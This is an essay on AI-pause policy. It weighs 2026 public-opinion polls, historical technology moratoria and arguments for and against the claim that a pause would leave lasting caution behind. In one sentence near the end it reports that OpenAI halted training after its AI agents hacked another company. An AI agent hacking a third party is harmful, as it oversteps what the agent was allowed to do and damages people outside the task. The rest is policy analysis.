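Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The table compares this survey with polls by Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov (2026).

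| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | – | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Polls by Pew in February and AP-NORC in September suggest that the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast either hardly changed or fell, despite the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's pauses and the industry's calls for a slowdown. The share was similar in both polls when people who were unsure are counted, but among those who gave an opinion it was 75% in the Pew poll and 65% in the AP-NORC poll. Pew asked whether AI was "advancing too quickly" and recorded people who were not sure, while AP-NORC asked about "developing" and nearly everyone chose one of its three answers. The AP-NORC interviews also ended on the day OpenAI confirmed that it was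 shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so they could not capture much of the reaction.

The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, according to Semafor's account of a survey by Gallup and Bentley University. Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes had been improving for two years before that. The increase was greatest among young adults, nearly half of whom now see more harm than good.

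In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 42% of respondents expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade, 17% expected a positive effect, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate it. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) bases its title on a comparison of five surveys. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. However, GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* notes that many people have mixed feelings, and the balance between hope and worry can vary from one survey to another.

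All this concern arose without a general pause. If the United States halted advanced AI development next year and two-thirds of Americans then said that AI had been moving too fast, the halt would not explain their answer, because about as many already said so before it. A further rise in the share who see more harm than good would not prove much either, since that share was already rising. Researchers would also have to account for the effect of whatever prompted the halt, which might be an accident far worse than the attack on Hugging Face.

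The thermostatic effect also makes questions about how fast AI is moving a poor measure of fear after a pause. Pollsters could add a question about how dangerous people think AI is.

Such an effect is more likely if AI becomes a partisan issue, and there are signs that it might. YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll that September, the figures were 76% and 54%. The gap may have widened because President Trump opposed a slowdown, fearing that it would give China an advantage. However, two polls by different organisations are not enough to establish a trend.

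### Differences between countries

In 2026 the polling firm Ipsos found that, on average across 32 countries, 50% of people said products and services that use AI make them nervous, and 51% said they make them excited. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people increasingly feel both at once. People in Asia and Latin America tended to be more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

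Britain is among the countries most anxious about AI. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons were nervous about it and only 29% were excited, 8 points fewer than in 2025. Ipsos suggests that some may have lost enthusiasm because AI had not lived up to the hype. If so, falling excitement can reflect disappointment as well as fear.

These differences between countries exist even though no country has a general AI pause. If Britain later joined a pause and India did not, greater nervousness in Britain than in India would not be evidence that the pause had caused it.

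Ipsos found that attitudes had shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and had changed little since. It attributes the shift to the arrival of ChatGPT. The open letter and Italy's suspension came within months of that launch, so a yearly survey cannot fully separate the effects of the three events. But because only Italy suspended the chatbot, comparing how attitudes changed there and in France or Spain would be a simple test of whether the suspension made people more nervous. The test might miss a short-lived effect, and people elsewhere also heard about the Italian decision.

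### Does concern about AI extend to other technologies?

The polls described here do not show whether people who worry about AI also distrust other technologies. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people about AI, gene editing and nuclear power, for example, and compare their answers. Even a close match could reflect a general disposition that existed before AI became a public concern.

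Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must have considered both important. However, the question about innovation concerned the government's approach to AI, not technology in general.

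A survey by EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, compares AI with other industries, but only on environmental damage. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry in the survey, but that the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points. Environmental concern about AI therefore partly follows a general partisan divide, but it is less partisan than concern about the other industries.

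Some people oppose data centres for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. Companies run AI in these centres, which use a great deal of electricity. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. When asked about their biggest concern, 29% chose higher electricity costs and 21% chose job losses. If a town stopped construction over concerns such as electricity costs, residents would learn that data centres are expensive to live near, but they would have no reason to become more cautious about AI itself.

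### An experiment on support for a pause

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, tested how news coverage affects support for an AI pause. It recruited 300 Americans online and asked whether laboratories should stop training systems more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months. Participants then read or watched an item about the dangers of AI and answered again. Some items argued directly for a halt, including a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a Time article calling for AI development to be shut down.

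| Proposal | Yes, before | Yes, after | Yes or maybe, before | Yes or maybe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories should pause | 24% | 39% | 61% | 73% |
| The government should impose a pause if they do not | 22% | 35% | 56% | 69% |

After the CNN interview, 54% supported a pause by laboratories, but support fell after a Fox News article. Each group had only about 50 people, so these differences are uncertain.

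Even the average increase may overstate the effect of seeing an item. The published summary describes no control group that answered twice without seeing an item in between, and participants could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. They also gave their second answer soon after seeing the item, so the increase may not have lasted.

The study suggests that hearing about danger makes people more willing to support a pause. It does not show whether learning of a pause makes people think AI is more dangerous, which is the relationship that matters here, and it covered only AI.

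Researchers could test both with experiments like those on mobile phones. They could give everyone the same description of a risk from AI and tell a random half that the government had paused development because of it. They could then ask how dangerous people found AI and technologies that resemble it to different degrees, such as self-driving cars, gene editing and new medicines. Telling a third group that the pause had ended after a successful safety review would show whether ending a pause reassures people, as ending the AstraZeneca suspension seems to have done.

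## The argument that an AI pause would leave lasting caution behind

No country has tried a general AI pause, so the claim that one would leave lasting caution behind is a forecast. Several writers have made it since the open letter of March 2023. Some expect the public to turn against progress, while others think a temporary halt would never end or would scare investors away for good.

### Who expects lasting caution

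Bloomberg Opinion's *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (2023) states the argument most plainly. The editors had little objection to a six-month pause on larger models, which they thought would hardly slow AI and might draw attention to safety. But they feared that the pause would grow into "a more generalized opposition to progress". As evidence, they cited the rest of the open letter proposing the pause, which asked for new regulators, an auditing system, and no powerful AI until developers were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. The editors called this a formula for stagnation, because nobody can be fully confident that a technology will do only good.

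That reply overstates what the letter asked for. The signatories wanted confidence rather than certainty, and only for powerful AI systems. The editorial also gives no example of a pause that turned a society against progress in general.

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, quoted the editors with approval on the blog Tech Liberation. He described a "technopanic" about AI that was growing faster than any he had seen in 31 years of working on technology policy, and preferred to rely on existing law, such as consumer protection, civil rights law and product recalls. In his account the panic produces the demand for a pause, so even if he is right about the panic, his account is not evidence that a pause would add to it.

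In a 2023 debate summarized in *Pause For Thought*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Matthew Barnett argued that an AI pause might last much longer than its supporters intended. He pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, and to agencies whose rules became so strict that the industry they regulated almost stopped building.

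In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning about the dangers of AI, lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. One is that a brief moratorium becomes a "de facto permaban". Another is a recession that lowers people's hopes for the future and makes them more inclined to fight over what there is. He favours moving quickly until very capable AI exists, then perhaps pausing briefly before releasing it widely.

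A newer version of the argument is about investment. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances because computing gets cheaper and investors keep spending more. A pause would break the momentum of investment, which would be hard to restart, and progress would then depend on cheaper computing alone. This could happen even if public opinion of AI stayed the same.

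### Who doubts it

The researcher Jeffrey Heninger made the main historical reply in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. Heninger argues that heavy regulation has often stopped one industry while the rest of society carried on, and that the same could happen with AI.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that people who stopped AI would take an extremely long time to restart it. Grace compares the worry to that of someone on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget about it. Grace also thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little, so the argument would not settle the matter even if it were correct.

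For a pause to leave wider and lasting caution that does more harm than good, several things would have to be true:

1. A temporary AI pause would tend to become long.
2. The pause would make people think AI more dangerous.
3. Their caution would extend to other technologies, or regulators would carry the restriction over.
4. The caution would outlast the reasons for it.
5. All this would cost more than the caution that would arise without a pause.

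Someone who thought each of these five claims was 70% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all five are true at about 17% (0.7⁵). The argument could still hold if the first claim were false, since a short pause might also leave lasting caution behind. But a person can accept one or two of the claims, as Barnett and wolajacy do, without having much reason to believe the rest.

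### Would a temporary pause become long?

Some past halts ended within months, while others led to longer restrictions. Biologists resumed gene splicing after seven months, and Italy unblocked ChatGPT after four weeks. But Germany's three-month reactor shutdown turned into a phase-out of nuclear power, and Switzerland's five-year halt to genetically modified crops is now due to last 25 years.

In the short halts, somebody could complete an assessment or meet a demand fairly quickly, and many people were waiting to use the technology again. AI also has many impatient users, but it is much less clear what assessment would end a pause. Bostrom suggests that rules allowing development once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but doubts that anyone could write the criteria precisely enough. Similarly, England's fracking moratorium has lasted partly because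 nobody could reliably predict the tremors.

Even a clear safety assessment might not be enough to end a pause. Nora Belrose, another participant in the 2023 debate whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, expected that when to lift a pause would become a culture-war issue almost unconnected with safety research. Germany set a precedent of sorts when it closed its nuclear reactors despite a fairly reassuring safety review.

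Bostrom also describes how a pause could continue even if no one wanted it to last forever. A swimmer who has decided to enter cold water may keep putting it off, because the discomfort is immediate and the pleasure comes later. Officials could do the same each time a launch date arrived. They could also keep delaying even if their preferences were consistent over time. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, they can wait a few decades, and by then their healthy, middle-aged successors will have the same reason to wait.

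Rivalry between states works against lasting caution. Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical" pause that the United States could take if it were two years ahead of China. The pause would start right before AI became dangerous and end after using up just under two years of that lead. A single company could similarly pause while ahead of its competitors, and Bostrom considers this type of pause the least likely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. At present, however, the leading companies are only months apart.

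A treaty would remove that pressure, which is one of the main reasons to expect the pause to end. Bostrom therefore thinks a tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent. Such a ban also looks hard to achieve. When the heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, China described the proposal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

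Governments have sometimes held back dangerous or expensive technologies for decades. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists many examples, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. People remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they abandoned, so restraint is probably more common than it seems. But Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. That still seems right about profits and control, but it looks dated on public dislike, because the paper came out before ChatGPT and the recent polls in which most Americans say AI is moving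 too fast.

Critics of a pause also disagree about what would happen when it ended. Many warn of an "overhang", in which chips and methods keep improving during the halt and companies then rush to use them, so that AI advances in one dangerous leap. wolajacy predicts an "AI winter", a long period in which money and interest drain away. A single pause could hardly produce both at full strength, because a rush needs funding and in a winter the investors would have left. A rush to build larger models would also mean that the pause had not made companies cautious. A short pause seems more likely to end in a rush, and a long one in a winter. AI Impacts expects progress in algorithms to slow sharply during a long pause as people and capital move to other industries.

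There is little evidence about whether a pause would deter investors for years. wolajacy cites the market's reaction to the recent crisis around Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, but a fall in share prices shows only that investors are nervous. Genentech's founders started their company the year after the recombinant DNA pause ended. A patient's death, rather than a moratorium, caused gene therapy to lose momentum for about a decade.

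Grace is right that valuable technologies tend to come back, but says little about how soon. Europe took eight years to loosen its rules on gene-edited crops after a court tightened them, and older kinds of modified crops still face the restrictions. Europeans could eat other food in the meantime, but people who wanted better AI might have no substitute and might press harder to end the pause.

A pause by a single company would probably be short. An open-ended government pause that followed a popular campaign against AI could easily last far longer than its first supporters intended.

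### Would it make people think AI more dangerous?

An AI pause would probably make people a little more cautious at first. In experiments, precautions made mobile phones seem slightly more dangerous, and people lost trust in the vaccines that regulators suspended in 2021. Over several years, attitudes have changed in different directions in different cases. Americans became more accepting of stem cell research while Bush's funding limits were in force, whereas European support for genetically modified food kept falling after approvals resumed.

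AI differs from most of these technologies because so many people have used it. Europeans who had never knowingly eaten genetically modified food had to rely on what governments and campaigners told them. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can weigh an official warning against their own experience, although that experience is little guide to the dangers of a far more capable system.

Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire by leaving people either too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on how it goes. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to support another when it matters. If governments ignore calls for a pause and no disaster follows, the people who made those calls could lose credibility, with the same result. AI companies might also respond by playing down the risks and pushing safety researchers aside.

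Alarm about AI can also spread without a pause. In 2023, with no general halt in force, Bostrom worried about a "social stampede to say negative things about AI", as The Daily Beast reported. He attributed this risk to warnings about AI, including his own. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the same interview, notes that he thought it possible but unlikely that society would overshoot and never build advanced AI. If he was right about the cause, rejecting a pause would not prevent the stampede, because the warnings would continue.

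An AI pause would most likely divide people. During the vaccine pauses, Americans who trusted the health agency tended to find the announcement reassuring, while those who distrusted it tended to find it alarming. If one party backed an AI pause and the other opposed it, their supporters' attitudes could similarly move in opposite directions, leaving the average change smaller than the change on either side.

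### Would the caution reach other technologies?

The Bloomberg editors' argument depends most on this claim, but it has the least support from past cases. Europeans grew more hopeful about nanotechnology while their governments were blocking genetically modified crops, and countries that gave up nuclear power often welcomed wind and solar energy. Attitudes toward fracking clearly spilled over to deep geothermal energy, which resembles it, but not to green hydrogen, which doesn't. If that pattern holds, an AI pause might make people warier of robots or self-driving cars, but not of new medicines or batteries.

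AI Impacts uses American nuclear power to make the same point about progress. In 1973 the government's Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Regulators kept adding requirements until new plants cost too much to build, yet other industries kept growing and innovating. AI Impacts says the country built no new plants for 45 years, but it counts from the start of construction on one plant in 1978 to the completion of another in 2023. The gap between construction starts was 35 years.

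The example is good evidence against a general collapse of innovation. It cannot show that nothing was lost, and AI Impacts accepts that American growth was probably slower than it would otherwise have been. The example also concerns output rather than attitudes, so Americans could have become somewhat warier of technology while the computer industry flourished.

An AI pause would be more likely to spread caution to other technologies through law than through public opinion, as Europe showed when it extended its rules for genetically modified crops to gene editing. The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence would affect some work outside AI from the start, because it would monitor advanced chips.

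#### Slower progress without more caution

AI has so many uses that a halt could slow other fields directly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. The objection also applies to nuclear power, because a factory that could not buy nuclear electricity could buy electricity from coal, but a laboratory that was counting on a better AI model might have no equivalent substitute.

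A pause could reduce innovation in other fields without making people there more cautious. Suppose a drug company plans to use the next generation of AI to search for new antibiotics, and a pause stops that generation from appearing. The company will probably find fewer antibiotics, even if its scientists, its investors and the drug regulator are as willing to take risks as before. This loss may be large, but it should end soon after the pause does, whereas caution might persist.

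If patents fell in a dozen fields after an AI pause, some people would blame a new fear of innovation, but the cause could be the pause's direct effect on work that relies on AI. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare fields that depend on AI with fields that hardly use it, and ask the public about both. A fall in patents only in the fields that depend on AI would suggest the direct effect.

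Most proposals for an AI pause would stop the training of more powerful systems and leave existing ones in use, so other fields would lose future improvements rather than tools they already have. AI Impacts argues that people in Silicon Valley overrate their own industry, since the information sector makes up 5.5% of the American economy. That figure understates how far AI reaches, because hospitals, banks and carmakers use software too.

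### Would the caution outlast its reasons?

Rules have tended to outlast the fears that prompted them. German concern about the environment returned to its earlier level within a year of the Fukushima accident. By the time the last reactors closed, most Germans opposed the nuclear phase-out, but it went ahead anyway. Regulation of engineered crops stayed strict long after biologists stopped worrying about the laboratory work that first caused concern. Genetically modified food is the main exception, because public support for it has also stayed low.

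In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a reason to expect lasting rules. He argues that regulators are predictably overcautious, usually preventing the bad things they are supposed to prevent but also many good things. Drug approval in the United States keeps out most dangerous medicines but makes new ones slow and expensive to develop. Alexander expects AI regulators to be overcautious too, and suggests that someone who fears AI could destroy the world might accept this.

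David Manheim, who favours strict regulation of AI, was "very much not convinced" that a policy would stay in place indefinitely after everyone had agreed it was irrelevant. After the debate, he also thought that its participants differed mainly in their predictions rather than their values, and that most of those who feared AI were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. That is encouraging about specialists, but voters and officials may be harder to persuade, as the Swiss crop moratorium suggests. A long political dispute can also prevent people from agreeing that a policy has become irrelevant.

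Even experts may never agree on whether the reasons for caution about AI have gone away. Biologists could test whether their weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, but it is much harder to test whether future AI systems will remain under control. A survey that found lasting fear after a pause would therefore not show that the fear was a mistake.

### Would an accident leave more caution than a pause?

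How much harm a pause would do depends on what would happen without one. A serious AI accident could also frighten people and lead to restrictions, perhaps much harsher ones, and the past cases suggest that disasters cause more public caution than moratoria do. COVID-19 did more than the 2014 pause to restrict virus research. BSE damaged Europeans' trust in food regulators before anyone halted genetically modified crops. Within three months, the Fukushima accident had ended Italy's plan to return to nuclear power.

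A simple comparison shows what matters. Let *M* be the caution that a pause itself creates and *A* the caution that follows a serious accident. Let *p* be the chance of an accident without a pause, and *q* the chance with one. The expected caution is *pA* without a pause and *M* + *qA* with one, so the pause adds to caution overall only if

*M* > (*p* − *q*) × *A*

If an accident would create ten times as much caution as a pause, the pause increases expected caution overall unless it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 10 percentage points. Nobody knows these numbers for AI. This calculation also assumes that the two effects add up, but a government that had already paused might react more calmly or more harshly to an accident.

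Supporters of a pause assume that it would make an accident less likely, but their opponents doubt this. Belrose expected the least careful researchers to join laboratories in countries that had not paused, and illegal laboratories in the pausing countries to train models remotely on hardware abroad. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could push the work into secret military programmes, and that a pause would prolong dangers from existing AI that a better system might have helped to reduce. If these effects were large enough, *q* would be higher than *p*, and the world could become more cautious because of both the pause and an accident.

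Many pauses also follow accidents. Germany closed its oldest reactors days after Fukushima, and OpenAI stopped training models for two weeks after its agents hacked another company. If governments stopped AI development only after a catastrophe, most of the fear would already exist, and the pause could increase or reduce it. German concern fell after the phase-out law, which is slight evidence that a pause can reduce fear.

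### Whether wider caution would be a bad thing

Whether wider caution is harmful, as assumed so far, depends on the risks. Caution about experiments that could start a pandemic might save many lives, while caution about gene therapy could leave patients without treatment. Someone who thinks society generally adopts new technology too quickly would see some spread of caution as a benefit.

For AI itself, Bostrom explains why a long delay could be so costly. The paper considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Suppose superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years, but had a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching it immediately would give people more expected years of life than never launching it if

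(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence extended life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would fall to 33%, so the conclusion depends heavily on how much medicine would improve.

Waiting can still make sense if it reduces the danger. In Bostrom's basic model, if launching AI today carries a 20% risk and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is more than nine years. Under these assumptions, caution that delayed AI by five years would hold it back far too long in the first case and not nearly long enough in the second.

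Bostrom's paper leaves future generations for later work, but many supporters of a pause care a great deal about them. For someone who counts everyone who might ever live, a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a very long delay. Häggström, who admires some of Bostrom's earlier work, calls the paper's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

People who agree about the value of the future may still disagree about what a world without advanced AI would be like. Alexander estimated about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, but at least a 50% chance that without AI humanity would be dead or in steep decline within a century, mainly because of engineered diseases and failing institutions. AI Impacts considers this far too pessimistic. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this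 century, and expects people without advanced AI to keep getting richer at an ordinary pace. Alexander still supports short, carefully designed pauses, so someone can fear stagnation without opposing every pause.

### Designing a pause to limit the spread

A narrow scope, an end date, stated conditions for resuming, and published reasons might keep caution from lasting or spreading. Each has a case in its favour but has failed elsewhere.

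| Feature | Where it may have helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Recombinant DNA pause, which covered two types of experiment | Gain-of-function pause, which covered 21 projects and came before a much broader ban |
| End date | Swiss nuclear moratorium, which ended after ten years | Swiss crop moratorium, which parliament kept extending |
| Stated conditions | Italy's block on ChatGPT, which ended after OpenAI responded | English fracking moratorium, because nobody could reliably predict the tremors |
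| Published reasons | AstraZeneca suspension, after which a regulator's verdict seems to have restored confidence | Mobile phone advice, which seemed no less alarming when people read the reason for it |

This evidence is weak because nobody has compared otherwise similar moratoria that differed in one of these features, and because governments may choose an end date or a narrow scope when the dispute is mild enough to end soon anyway. The closest to a fair comparison is between the two Swiss moratoria, which both had end dates. Voters declined to renew the nuclear moratorium, but parliament could extend the one on crops without asking them. Who can change an end date, and how easily, may matter more than whether there is one.

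Most of the features would also do more to shorten a pause than to stop caution from spreading to other technologies. Only scope directly affects that spread. England's fracking rules apply only above a set volume of fluid, and ministers have relied on that limit to leave smaller operations alone. Similarly, officials would have less room to extend a pause on training runs above a stated amount of computing than a pause on "dangerous AI". But companies can work around a precise limit, as Belrose expected them to do by building models that used fewer resources more efficiently.

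Conditions for lifting a ban work best if someone can meet them and someone else can check. Requiring strong public support, as the 2025 public statement does, would keep the decision democratic, but any fear the ban created could influence it. Requiring an independent body to complete a list of tests by a set date would avoid this problem, if such tests exist.

Bostrom also thinks a pause is easier to withdraw if officials order it for practical reasons than if it results from a mass movement against AI. The cases fit this fairly well, since halts based on broad objections, such as those to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, have generally lasted longer than halts for technical safety checks. A narrower agreement between the United States and China might also limit the danger. Both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest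 computing centres were idle.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes a version of the pause that answers much of wolajacy's worry about restarting. One company would stop its most advanced training, move the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them, and resume if other companies did not follow. Because the company would keep its people and income, it could restart quickly.

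A pause with a fixed end date could also be useful practice. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes independently, counts the ability to steer and restrain AI development as one of three things that safety depends on (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). A first pause that ended on time might make a later one easier to accept, much as biologists came to treat Asilomar as a model. But the end date can arrive before anyone has solved the problem that prompted the pause. A government that still lets development resume on schedule accepts more danger from AI to reduce the risk of lasting caution.
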